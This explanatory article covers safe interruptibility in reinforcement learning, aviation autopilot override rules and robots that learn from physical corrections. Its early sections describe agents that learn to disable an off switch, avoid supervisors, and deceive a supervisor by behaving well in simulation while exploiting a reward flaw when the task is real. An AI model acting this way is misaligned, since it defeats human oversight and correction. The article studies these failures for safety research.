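The reward *R* belongs to the action the machine executed. If the policy chose "forward" and the supervisor made the robot stop, the algorithm uses the poor result to update its estimate for "stop" and leaves its estimate for "forward" unchanged. The second term is calculated as if the machine will execute the best available action in the next state, whether or not a supervisor would intervene there. Neither term contains *P*ₐ, so overrides change how often the machine tries each action but not what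 the algorithm learns from each try. As long as the machine keeps trying every action in every state, it ends up with the policy that would be best without overrides.

Sarsa replaces the maximum with the value of one particular next action:

*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′).

When someone can override the policy, *a*′ could be either the action that the machine executed or an action drawn from the policy, even if the machine never executed it. Langlois and Everitt call the first version Empirical Sarsa and the second Virtual Sarsa. In Empirical Sarsa, if supervisors often stop the robot in a certain corridor, the low value of stopping there passes back to the steps that led into it, and the robot learns to avoid the corridor. Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides, as Q-learning does.

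Other methods maximise reward directly. An evolution strategy, for example, tries random variations of a policy and favours those that receive more total reward. Every consequence of an override affects that total, so the search can find any way of avoiding overrides that increases total reward. The policy may avoid places where overrides happen, as with Empirical Sarsa, or it may change its behaviour so that the supervisor has no reason to step in.

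Leike and colleagues attributed such differences to whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy. On-policy algorithms, such as Sarsa, learn the value of the policy the machine is following, while off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning, can learn about a better one. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy but reaches the same result as Q-learning. According to Langlois and Everitt, the differences depend on the equation that the algorithm solves in the long run.

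### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on slightly modified versions of two environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In the first, an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, for up to 100 steps. The way to the goal leads through a corridor where, half the time, a supervisor interrupts the agent and keeps it there until the end. The agent can take a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. This earns more points, but the designers want the agent to leave the button alone.

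In the second environment, a bottle of whisky stands between the agent and the gold, which is worth 50 points. Drinking the whisky earns 5 points but makes 90% of the agent's later moves random, so the agent takes much longer to reach the gold. Here the designers want the agent to foresee this effect and walk around the bottle.

Langlois and Everitt designed a third test to study supervision. The agent chooses whether to perform a task for real, which earns 2 points, or in a simulation, which earns none. In either case, it can exploit a flaw in the reward to earn an extra point. Before the real task, a supervisor runs the policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, she aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. One time in ten, the agent gets the version it did not choose.

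| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | Behaviour in the third test | Average points in the third test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses the real task, exploits the flaw everywhere | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Chooses the real task, exploits the flaw everywhere | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation, exploits the flaw everywhere | 0.6 |
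| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Chooses the real task, exploits the flaw only there | 2.7 |

(The averages follow from the rules of the test and the policies that the algorithms learned.)

Every algorithm that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky. In both environments, something replaces the action that the policy chose. Each algorithm either accounts for such replacements in both environments or ignores them in both, because it has no information about whether a supervisor or the whisky caused them.

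The third test shows that an agent that takes overrides into account can learn to deceive its supervisor. The evolution strategy found a policy that behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw when the task is real. This policy averaged more than the 1.8 points an agent would get by doing both versions properly. Q-learning scored worst, but Langlois and Everitt call it arguably preferable because its open cheating shows the supervisor that the reward is wrong.

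An algorithm can pass both of the first two tests if its designers choose which action to record in each. For the off switch, they record the action that the machine executed, and Q-learning ignores the interruption. For the whisky, they record the action that the policy chose and count the stumbling as part of the environment. Q-learning then learns that, after a drink, a step towards the gold often leads somewhere else, so it avoids the whisky. This method works only if the modification depends solely on what the policy would do in the current state. The supervisor in the third test bases her decision on what the policy would do in a different state, so she can't be treated as part of the environment, whichever action the designers record.

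The designers of a robot arm could make the same choice about a push. Because the motor's force *u* and the hand's force *d* add up, the arm moves as if the motor had produced *u* + *d*. If a disturbance observer estimates *d*, the training program can record *u* + *d* as the executed action, and an algorithm like Q-learning would then treat the bystander's grab as an override and not as a property of the arm. However, the estimate also includes friction and payload. An algorithm that attributed all of it to overrides would repeat the mistake with the whisky, because it would learn to control an arm without friction or load and do badly with the real one. A shove to a humanoid's torso usually has no equivalent motor command, so it has to count as part of the environment.

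### Two routes

A small example shows how much the record matters. A delivery robot can take a short route for a reward of 10 or a long one for a reward of 8. On the short route, a supervisor stops it with probability *p*, and the reward is then 0.

If the record shows that the robot executed a different action, "stop", the result counts against stopping. Going ahead on the short route keeps its value of 10, and the robot takes that route whatever *p* is. If the record shows that the robot went ahead and the environment responded with a payoff of 0, the short route is worth

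10(1 − *p*),

which is less than 8 once *p* exceeds 0.2. Designers who train for robustness may instead price any interference at the worst that could happen. If that is −10, the short route is worth

10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 10 − 20*p*,

and the robot abandons it once *p* exceeds 0.1.

| How the designers treat a stop | Value at *p* = 0.05 | Value at *p* = 0.15 | Value at *p* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
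| As a different action | 10 (short route) | 10 (short route) | 10 (short route) |
| As the environment's response | 9.5 (short route) | 8.5 (short route) | 7 (long route) |
| As a worst case of −10 | 9 (short route) | 7 (long route) | 4 (long route) |

At *p* = 0.15, the supervisor could do the same thing on the same trips, and the robot would either keep using the short route or avoid it, depending on a number the designers chose.

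Neither response is always right. If the supervisor stops the robot to inspect its cargo, it should keep coming past her. If she stops it because the floor is wet, it should take the long route, but a robot that ignores her stops will come back every day. That robot also earns only 7 on average at *p* = 0.3, when it could earn 8. A robot that switches to the long route earns the same whether it has done what she wanted or just found a way to avoid her.

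Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the record can introduce its own bias. Suppose the robot slips on 30% of its trips along the short route, and the supervisor catches it each time. If the designers delete those trips, only successful ones remain, and the route seems to be worth 10, though without the supervisor it would be worth 7 at most. El Mhamdi and colleagues' method avoids this bias by assuming that interruptions do not depend on how a step turns out, but human supervisors often intervene because something is turning out badly.

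Engineers already face this choice when they train a policy behind a safety filter, a program that checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared four kinds of record on a simulated drone:

- the policy's own action, with the reward that followed
- the same, minus a penalty for needing the filter
- the executed action
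- both the penalised record and the executed action

The results are averages over five learning algorithms, with ten training runs each. The penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Recording the executed action helped when the filter picked the safe action closest to the policy's choice, but made learning worse when the filter picked a safe action at random.

The harm was especially clear with PPO, an on-policy algorithm that is widely used in robotics. PPO assumes that its training data come from the current policy, and a replaced action does not, so the record that makes Q-learning indifferent to a supervisor can spoil training with PPO. There is little theory about this problem. PPO is a policy-gradient algorithm, and Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether algorithms of that sort could easily become safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, an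 older policy-gradient algorithm, on a machine that tends to execute the actions the policy is least likely to choose. REINFORCE converged to a policy unlike those of the other four algorithms, and they left the explanation to future work.

The penalty's success with a safety filter may not carry over to a human supervisor. A filter based on a sound model steps in when it can't verify that an action is safe, so a policy that learns to need it less has mostly learned to act safely. A human supervisor may step in because the reward itself is wrong. If the designers also penalise the policy for her interventions, it has an incentive to avoid them in any way that works, including by keeping her from noticing a problem without fixing it.

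### How much is up to the designer?

Whether a person pushed the robot, what she wanted and whether she was right are facts regardless of what the record shows, and a designer can be mistaken about them. The rule that an intentional push on the end of the arm is a correction is a claim about how people behave, which researchers could test by asking people why they pushed. Better sensors and longer histories give the machine access to more of these facts, and methods such as the one in *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) try to infer intent from contact forces.

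But a machine that knew all these facts would still need instructions about how to respond. It has to decide whether to give way now and whether to behave differently next time, and the answers can differ. The warehouse robot should let the operator bring it in from the rain but still go out again tomorrow. The robot with the drink should give way and also change what it does next time. A robot that slips on a wet floor has nobody to obey but should still learn from the slip. A robot should usually neither give way to a prankster's shove nor learn from it. Designers also have to choose how strong an input must be to count as a correction, as aircraft and car makers do when they set override thresholds.

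A machine can treat two inputs differently only if they produce different signals, and its designers decide whether it should. In ordinary robot training, designers have usually counted every push as part of the environment without discussing that choice.

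## How do aircraft and cars let people override automatic control?

Makers of aircraft, cars and industrial robots decide in advance what happens when a person opposes the automatic control. Most let the person take over by pushing hard enough or using a separate switch, a rule that involves no judgement about the person. In aviation, some of these rules became mandatory only after an accident in which an autopilot, working as designed, cancelled what its pilots were doing.

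### China Airlines Flight 140

On 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300-600R was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with the first officer flying by hand. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission (1996) used the flight recorders to reconstruct what followed in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*. At about 1,070 ft, the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which pilots use to abandon a landing and climb away. Thrust increased, and the aircraft levelled off above its descent path. The captain noticed the mistake and told him to disengage go-around mode, and the first officer pushed the control column forward to get back down. Thirteen seconds after the mistake, one of them switched on both autopilots, perhaps hoping they would return the aircraft to the descent path. But go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots' reference was a climb.

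Two surfaces on the tail then worked against each other. The stabilizer is the main horizontal surface, which a motor tilts slowly to keep the aircraft in balance (pilots call this trimming). The elevators are smaller hinged surfaces along its rear edge, which the pilot moves with the column. On the A300, a firm push on the column mechanically disconnected the autopilot from the elevators, so the first officer gained control of them, but the stabilizer stayed under automatic control. While he held the elevators nose-down, the autopilot tilted the stabilizer nose-up from 5.3° to 12.3° in about 18 seconds. That was close to the stabilizer's limit, and a degree of stabilizer movement has much more effect than a degree of elevator movement.

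In the feedback loop, the commanded climb was the reference *r* and the first officer's push was the disturbance *d*. The stabilizer behaved much like integral action. It kept tilting while the push kept the aircraft from following the commanded climb, and it stayed tilted afterwards. The first officer switched the autopilots off after about 30 seconds, which left the stabilizer at 12.3°. Two seconds later he told the captain, "I still cannot push it down".

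As the aircraft slowed and its nose rose, an automatic stall protection system increased the thrust, which raised the nose further. The captain took over and pushed the column fully forward, but the aircraft kept climbing. He then added thrust to abandon the landing. The nose rose to more than 52° above the horizon, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the ground 100 seconds after the slip with the lever, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

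The commission found no malfunction that contributed to the accident. It listed twelve factors, including the captain's late takeover and poor coordination between the pilots, so the autopilot's resistance is only part of the explanation. But the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1994) judged that the accident would probably not have happened if the autopilot had disconnected when the pilot pushed, or if an alert had warned the crew that the stabilizer was moving.

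### Disconnecting the autopilot by force

Airbus already had a remedy. Crews and autopilots had worked against each other in serious incidents in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In the last of these, an Airbus A310 approaching Moscow pitched up violently three times, and its autopilot disconnected only when the first of these climbs took it above 1,500 ft. Airbus responded by gradually extending a function that switches the autopilot off when a pilot pushes or pulls the column with more than 15 kgf, or about 147 N:

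| Modification for the A300-600 | Where force on the column disconnects the autopilot |
|---|---|
| Approved in 1988 | All modes except go-around, and except the final landing phase below 400 ft |
| Issued in 1993 | Also in go-around mode above 400 ft |
| Available by 1996 | Also below 400 ft |

The 1993 version would have covered Flight 140, because the first officer was pushing against the autopilot between about 1,040 and 700 ft. The commission concluded that this version would have disconnected the autopilots and kept the stabilizer from reaching such an extreme position. But Airbus had only recommended the change, and China Airlines planned to modify each flight control computer when it next needed repair, which none had before the accident.

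France made the modification mandatory in August 1994. The US Federal Aviation Administration followed with a directive, FAA (1994), that gave airlines 60 days to comply. A later directive, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A310 and A300-600 Series Airplanes* (1998), estimated that the work would take one hour of labour per aircraft and cost $60, with free parts.

The remaining gap below 400 ft was deliberate. Airbus argued that pilots need only slight inputs so close to the ground and that the forces should not become very high before landing. The NTSB objected that the stabilizer would still have time to reach its limit, and asked for a disconnect that worked at any altitude and in any mode. For aircraft with only the 1993 change, the 1998 directive still warned that below 400 ft "the autotrim will trim against pilot input".

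The French directive *Airworthiness Directive 94-185-165(B) R2* (GSAC, 1996) records the modification that closed this gap. Another French directive, *Introduction of autopilot disconnection by stick force* (2004), required most older A300s to let pilots disconnect the autopilot by force on the stick in all flight phases. According to FlightGlobal's *Disconnect option*, the Nagoya accident also led European regulators to change how they treated autopilot disconnection during precision approaches.

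The NTSB reported that autopilots on Boeing and Douglas aircraft could already disconnect when the pilot's elevator position differed from the autopilot's, or when the pilot pushed hard on the column or used the trim switch. Some aircraft also had cutout switches that stopped the stabilizer motor if the pilot moved the column against it. On the A300, the trim switches on the column did nothing in go-around mode. The cockpit recorder picked up the sound of someone pressing one of these switches three times while the autopilots were on.

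### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software moved the stabilizer to push the nose down while the pilots were trying to keep it up.

The software, called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), worked during manual flight to give the column the heavier feel that certification rules require near a stall. According to the *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), MCAS relied on a single sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor's reading was wrongly high, MCAS trimmed the nose down. A pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later it trimmed the nose down again. Each command moved the stabilizer another increment,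 whatever its current position.

On the Lion Air flight, the automatic trim moved the nose down more than twenty times in six and a half minutes. The captain countered most of these with several seconds of nose-up trim. After he handed over control, the first officer used shorter nose-up inputs, and the trim setting fell from 5.4 to 0.3 units in under a minute. By then the first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force (about 410 N).

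MCAS on the 737 MAX acted on a false sensor reading and was not holding a reference against the pilots. It stopped when they used the trim switch, but releasing the switch reset it so that it could start again. At Nagoya, the autopilot had accurate readings and opposed the pilot because his push took the aircraft off its reference. A better sensor signal would therefore have prevented the unwanted commands on the 737 MAX but made no difference at Nagoya.

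The accidents are still relevant to how to design an override. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a post on an engineer's blog, quotes an international review which found that moving the column was enough to stop a runaway stabilizer on every earlier Boeing aircraft. Satcom Guru's *Connecting Dots from Command to Action* (2019) explains that Boeing designed MCAS to keep trimming despite opposing column movement, because it had to work when a pilot approaching a stall might be pulling back on the column. With a faulty sensor, however, the computer received the same signals whether the pilot was pulling back to save the aircraft or was about to stall it.

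The NTSB reports that on the same Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew did stop the problem by using two separate switches to cut off the stabilizer's electric motor. When the captain switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut it off again. The next day's crew had the same switches but did not identify the problem as a runaway stabilizer, and neither their manual nor their training had covered MCAS.

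In the redesign, MCAS compares two angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5°. It can trim only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and using the trim switch no longer resets it. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabilizer. According to Boeing's *737 MAX Software Updates*, pilots can always counteract its commands by pulling back on the column. MCAS therefore doesn't have to recognise a pilot's correction, because it can no longer move the stabilizer far enough to overpower it.

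### Rules for aircraft, cars and robots

The US certification rule for autopilots on large aircraft, section 25.1329 of the federal regulations, requires a quick-disconnect button on each pilot's control wheel and a distinct warning when the autopilot disengages. It also forbids an autopilot from creating a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force, but it doesn't specify that force in newtons. A manufacturer can comply by making the autopilot disconnect when the crew overrides it or by ensuring that the crew can safely work against it while it stays engaged.

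For cars, UN Regulation 79 limits the steering-wheel force needed to override a lane-keeping system to 50 N, about a third of the force that disconnects the A300's autopilot. Manufacturers may make the system easier to override. The limit covers only the effort of steering against the system, which can go back to keeping the lane once the driver relaxes.

Regulation 157, which covers cars that drive themselves within a lane on motorways, also addresses the risk of accidental override. The threshold for overriding by steering must be high enough that a knee knocking the wheel doesn't trigger it. The threshold must include both a force and a duration, and it varies with whether the driver is paying attention. The difference from the lane-keeping rules makes sense, since a driver using lane keeping is supposed to be holding the wheel and watching the road, while one using the more automated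 system may be doing something else. Regulation 171, a later rule for driver assistance systems that still need the driver's supervision, also keeps the driver able to override them.

The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, relies more on separate modes and devices. Its 2025 edition covers hand guiding, in which a person moves the robot directly. Typically the person holds a handle with an enabling switch, and the robot stops if they let go. Because hand guiding is a separate mode, the controller can treat a force on the handle as a command, whereas it would resist the same force in automatic operation.

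The standard also provides for protective stops, which halt the robot when, for example, a safety sensor detects someone in its workspace. A protective stop keeps the robot's program ready to resume. It would have saved the child in the arm's path, but unless someone changed the program, the arm would continue along the same line after restarting.

Most of these rules need no model of the person. For the A300, the whole test is

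|*F*| > 147 N,

where *F* is the force on the column. The autopilot does not need to represent the pilot or why the pilot is pushing. (Regulation 157 is a partial exception, since the car has to monitor the driver's attention.) A test this simple works because of where the designers apply it. Hardly anything except a pilot pushes hard on a control column, so the entry point already separates most corrections from most disturbances. A humanoid robot's shoulder is different, because doors, furniture and passers-by can all push on it. The same threshold there would stop the robot for a heavy door as readily as for its owner.

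The test also doesn't check whether the person is right. At Nagoya, it would have given control to a crew that wanted to continue a landing in the wrong mode. The commission still thought the disconnect would have helped, because the aircraft would then have responded normally to the pilots.

### What thresholds and switches cost

A low threshold can lead to accidental overrides. In 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 was busy with a faulty landing-gear light. Investigators concluded that someone probably bumped the control column and released the autopilot's altitude hold. Nobody noticed the slow descent, and the aircraft crashed in the Florida Everglades. Pilots can also activate a separate control by accident. The go-around lever on the A300 sat just below the thrust lever's knob, and pilots triggered it with the same finger movement they used to grip the knob. The Nagoya commission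 concluded that this arrangement made accidental activation possible in normal use.

The equipment that detects an override can also fail. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A300 B2 and B4 Series Airplanes* (2005) followed several reports of pitch trim disconnecting because the wiring to a torque-limiting lever was too short. The FAA warned that a crew trying to override the autopilot could lose trim and therefore control of the aircraft. Crews may not notice that a disconnect has stopped working until they need it, which is presumably why the 1998 directive required airlines to test the function at least every 18 months, at about seven hours of work per test.

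A high threshold misses weak corrections. If a pilot pushes against the A300's autopilot with 140 N, just below the limit, the autopilot stays engaged, and in some modes the stabilizer may keep moving against the push. Corrections can also be too short. Each of the Lion Air first officer's brief presses on the trim switch interrupted MCAS, but none lasted long enough to reverse the trim MCAS had already applied.

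Stiffness also affects how quickly a person reaches a force threshold. The bystander who grabbed the moving robot arm would reach 147 N after about three seconds if the arm was stiff, but only after about 37 seconds if it was soft. A robot trained to give way at 10 N might never reach that threshold. A compliant robot would therefore need either a much lower threshold, which accidental contact would cross more often, or a different signal, such as how far the arm has moved from its path.

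A rule that varies by mode also requires people to know which mode the machine is in. The Nagoya captain warned the first officer twice that go-around mode was still active, so both had reason to know that the reference was wrong. They could have changed it from the control panel, but selecting landing mode alone did not cancel a go-around. They first had to select two other modes, one for vertical and one for sideways guidance. The commission thinks the crew probably pressed only the landing button. An FAA bulletin later told inspectors to make sure training covered disconnecting the autopilot with the button on the control wheel or from the mode panel.

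The captain may also have expected the column to work as it did on the Boeing 747, which he had flown before. The A300 allowed pilots to assist the autopilot by pushing on the column in one part of an approach, which could have led the crew to believe they could do so throughout. Their manual described the override as protection against a malfunctioning autopilot but prohibited overriding one that was working normally. The commission points out that the manual gave pilots no criterion for telling the two situations apart.

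A warning sound might have alerted the pilots that the stabilizer was moving. Airbus originally designed the A300-600 to sound a tone whenever the stabilizer kept moving, in both automatic and manual flight. British regulators found that it sounded too often during automatic landings and asked Airbus to reduce it, but Airbus removed it completely for flight with the autopilot in command. On the night of the accident, the cockpit was dark, and the only signs that the stabilizer was moving were two position indicators and a pair of turning wheels beside the pilots' seats.

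## Can a machine infer that a push is meant as a correction?

A force threshold lets a person take over from a machine, but it doesn't change what the machine does once it is back in control. Some robots use a push to infer how they should do the rest of the task. In experiments, this saves people a lot of effort, provided the designers have foreseen what people might want to correct.

### A push as evidence about the objective

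The Robohub article about the spilled drink described a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an objective from someone's behaviour. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) developed the method, and *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) extended it.

The robot scores each possible path by its features, which are measurable properties such as the cup's height above the table, its tilt or its distance from a laptop:

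score = *θ*₁*Φ*₁ + *θ*₂*Φ*₂ + …

Here *Φ*₁ is the total of the first feature along the path, and the weight *θ*₁ determines how much that feature matters and whether it is good or bad. The designers choose the features, but the robot has to learn the weights, which the method assumes the person already knows.

It also assumes that people push roughly optimally:

*P*(push | *θ*) ∝ exp(*Q*(push, *θ*)).

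*Q* is the total score the robot can still achieve if the push is added to its own motor command, minus a penalty for the person's effort. If one push has a *Q* 2 points higher than another, it is *e*² (about 7) times as likely. So people usually push in a helpful direction, but they can make mistakes.

The robot uses Bayes' rule to treat each push as evidence about *θ*. Losey and colleagues point out that designers who regarded pushes as random disturbances would give each push the same probability whatever *θ* is. The robot's beliefs about *θ* would then never change. In this method, the designers therefore build into the robot's model an assumption about whether pushes are corrections or disturbances. The robot doesn't work out whether a particular push was intentional, so a heavy shopping bag could mislead it, as it could the CHIP controller.

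An exact calculation would be far too slow for an arm with seven joints, so the robot keeps only its best guess at *θ*. It also plans as if nobody will push it again, which prevents it from relying on people to move it. When someone does push, it goes through three steps:

1. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push, keeping the two ends fixed, and treats the result as the path the person wants.
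2. It calculates how the features of the wanted path differ from those of the planned one, Δ*Φ*, and changes the weights to *θ*_new = *θ*_old + *α*Δ*Φ*, where *α* sets the speed of learning.
3. It plans the best path for the new weights, and an impedance controller follows that path.

The rule in step 2 looks for weights that make the wanted path score much better than the planned one without moving far from the old weights. For a single weight, this means maximising

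*θ*Δ*Φ* − (*θ* − *θ*_old)²/(2*α*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives *θ* = *θ*_old + *α*Δ*Φ*.

Suppose that a robot carries a cup at a height of *h* metres above a table, and that its most direct route has *h* = 0.5. Let its score be

−(*h* − 0.5)² + *θh*,

where the first term penalises detours and the second contains the height feature. The best height is then *h* = 0.5 + *θ*/2. The robot starts with *θ* = 0 and carries the cup at 50 cm. Someone who fears that the cup will break if it slips pushes the arm down, and the robot calculates a wanted path at 40 cm. With *α* = 2, the new weight is 2 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.2, which makes 40 cm the best height. The robot stays there after she lets go. A second push of the same size would bring it down to 30 cm, whereas a robot that only yields would go back up to 50 cm each time.

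Her push enters the loop at the plant, like the bystander's, but it changes the reference by updating the weights, so it also affects parts of the task that she never touched. If she pushes the arm closer to one table, it will also pass closer to the next one. In a simulation by Losey and colleagues, a robot that simply adopted the bent path from step 1 needed more corrections to keep a cup away from a laptop than one that updated its weights, because each push changed only the nearby part of its path.

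The arm still resists her slightly as she pushes. Losey and colleagues could have removed this resistance by always planning from the arm's current position, but they kept it because it lets a person feel where the planned path leads. Once the path has moved to where she wants it, the resistance disappears and she can stop pushing.

### Tests against a robot that only yields

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people, all with technical backgrounds. A robot arm carried a cup but tilted it, held it too high above the table or moved it over a laptop. The researchers showed participants the desired path and asked them to correct the robot with as little physical contact as possible. Each participant did every task twice with the robot learning from pushes and twice with it only yielding to them.

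The learning robot needed significantly less force and less contact time, and its movements were closer to the desired ones (*p* < 0.0001 for all three). Participants also rated both robots on a seven-point scale, on which higher is better:

| | Only yields | Learns |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
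| Responses were easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Responses were not surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The differences in the last two rows were not significant. One participant thought the learning robot sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode" after a hard push.

In each task, the learning robot had to learn only the weight of the feature that needed correcting, which made the task easier. Participants also had no reason to push except to correct the robot, so the study could not show what the robot would learn from an accidental bump.

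With more features, even a deliberate push can teach the robot something unintended. A person who pushes a cup down may also tilt it slightly. The update rule then changes the weights for both height and tilt, and the person has to undo the change to the tilt weight. Losey and colleagues therefore tried a version that updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. With a simulated person who made such mistakes, this version reduced the average number of time steps that needed a correction from 5.2 to 3.6.

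They then compared the two versions in a study with twelve people. When both height and tilt were wrong at the start, the one-feature version learned more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, it protected the weight for tilt but learned the weight for height less accurately. It made fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks, but participants did not push for less time or with less force.

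### When the robot has no feature for what is wrong

A robot can learn the right weights only if it has a feature for what the person wants to change. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot with a feature for its height above the table but none for its distance from people. When a woman pushes the robot's arm away from her body, she also happens to lower it, so the robot learns to stay closer to the table.

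Their remedy is to check how efficiently the push produced the change that the robot registered. Someone who wanted the arm lower would have pushed it straight down. The robot calculates a confidence

*β* = *k* / [2(|*u*|² − |*u*\*|²)],

where *u* is the actual push, *u*\* is the weakest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and *k* is the number of directions in which a person can push. Suppose that there are two directions, down and sideways, and that only downward force affects the height. For a push of 8 N down and 1 N sideways, |*u*|² is 65 and |*u*\*|² is 64, so *β* = 1. For a push of 3 N down and 10 N sideways, the values are 109 and 9, and *β* is only 0.01.

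To interpret these numbers, the researchers recorded twelve people correcting features that they had asked them to correct. They then calculated *β* with and without the relevant feature in the robot's list. It was significantly higher when the robot had the feature. From these recordings, the robot can estimate the probability *p* that a push concerned something it has a feature for, and the update becomes

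*θ*_new = *θ*_old + *αp*Δ*Φ*.

If *p* were 0.05, the push that brought the cup down from 50 to 40 cm would lower it by only half a centimetre.

In a further study with twelve people, the robot lacked the relevant feature in half of the tasks. In those tasks, the confidence estimate brought its movements significantly closer to the desired ones. When the robot had the feature, the estimate made no significant difference. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the estimate, but they did not think the robot understood the task or completed it any better.

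That is expected, because the estimate keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but does not help it learn what the person wanted. When *p* is close to zero, the weights stay as they were and the arm returns to its old path, as it would after a gust of wind. In the robot's model, such pushes are random noise around its current path. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) suggests that an assistive robot may dismiss corrections it cannot explain and carry on with its task. The robot therefore still treats a correction its designers did not foresee as a disturbance.

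The arm heading for a child might have features for speed and height but none for people. The bystander's grab would be an inefficient way to change either, so the robot would give it little weight and continue once she let go. This is a serious weakness because people are especially likely to need to intervene in situations the designers did not anticipate.

Designers could instead have the robot respond to the same low confidence by stopping to ask for clarification, as Bobu and colleagues suggest for robots that work on a shared task with a person. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) also turns to the person, using targeted explanations to recover a reward that has gone wrong. A low *β* can result from an accidental bump as well as an unforeseen correction, so a robot that stopped every time would often stop unnecessarily. Near people, unnecessary stops are probably still better than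 ignoring them.

The estimate can also be wrong when the robot's confidence is high. In another experiment, twelve people guided the arm by hand to show it how to keep a cup away from their bodies. The robot had no feature for keeping the cup away from a person, but it had one for keeping it away from a laptop, and some of the paths also stayed well clear of the laptop. From such a path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Adding features would not necessarily prevent this, because with enough of them, some combination will explain almost any single movement. Bobu and colleagues think that a robot with many features would need much more varied input to discover that one is missing.

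Low confidence can also come from a wrong assumption about people. When the researchers asked participants to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's formula favoured lowering it to table height immediately, so a single demonstration looked like a poor attempt even though the robot had the right feature. The robot identified the objective only after combining all twelve demonstrations.

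### Sequences and timing

The basic update rule treats each push as separate evidence, even when several pushes form one correction. To get a cup around a laptop, someone might pull the robot's arm back and then push it sideways. By itself, the pull suggests that the person wants the cup kept further back.

*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) models a person correcting a robot as balancing immediate improvement against the result later in the task. Across its remote and in-person experiments, people conveyed their objective better to a robot that used the sequence of corrections than to one that treated each correction separately or one that used only the final path. The robot that used the sequence could also learn during the task, whereas one that uses only the final path has to wait until the end.

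The timing of an intervention is also informative. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects, and who could pause the arm and show it a better path. They assume that the person thought the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse until she stepped in, and that the path she then showed was better than the one it replaced, though not necessarily the best possible.

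These assumptions produce many pairs of situations, one of which should be better than the other. A neural network learns to assign each situation a value so that the values agree with the pairs as far as possible. The model allows for errors. If one situation's value is 0.1 higher than another's, the modeled probability that the person prefers the first is about 84%.

The comparisons from after the intervention were especially useful for inferring where the person wanted the object to go. Those from before it better predicted when she would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds in one set of tests. Combining the two worked well for both tasks, even for people whose corrections were not in the training data. Shuffling the values from before an intervention made most of the predictions worse, so the trend in the robot's behaviour mattered.

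Timing might help a robot recognise a correction, because there is no obvious reason for accidental bumps to become more common as its behaviour gets worse. Wang and Fitzgerald did not test this. All their data came from runs with a real correction, and their predictions of when people would step in relied on knowing the true goal. They also have not yet used the learned values to change what a robot does. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) is about learning from changes to the robot's environment rather than from pushes.

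### Intended or accidental?

A robot could also classify a contact before deciding whether to learn from it. *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025) describes a robot that detects a contact, decides whether it was intentional and, if so, may try to infer what the person wants. The robot may also have to decide whether it touched a person, and a test based on softness can mistake an elbow for an object or a soft workpiece for a person.

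The intention classifier of Lippi and colleagues ignores the direction of the force, so it would classify a push towards a child the same way as a push away from the child if the force rose and fell identically. To avoid mistaking contact with the robot's work for a human touch, the researchers first record the task a few times with nobody touching the arm, then subtract the forces they expect the task itself to produce. The accidental contacts in their training data were presumably staged, and real ones may look different.

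Touch classifiers can be fairly accurate in small tests. In *Tactile-Based Human Intent Recognition for Robot Assistive Navigation* (2025), a classifier distinguished five commands by the pressure of a user's hand on a sensor. It was right slightly more than 90% of the time in a test with five people. It chose "speed up" too often, because the palm often presses forward a little even when the user means "stop". All the touches were intentional, so the error rate for telling corrections from accidental touches could be quite different.

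Even 90% accuracy would not be enough if corrections were rare. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 contacts are corrections, the rest are accidents, and a classifier labels 90% of each correctly. It would identify 45 corrections, but it would also label 95 accidents as corrections. If a robot changed its objective after every contact labelled as a correction, about two-thirds of those changes would be based on accidents.

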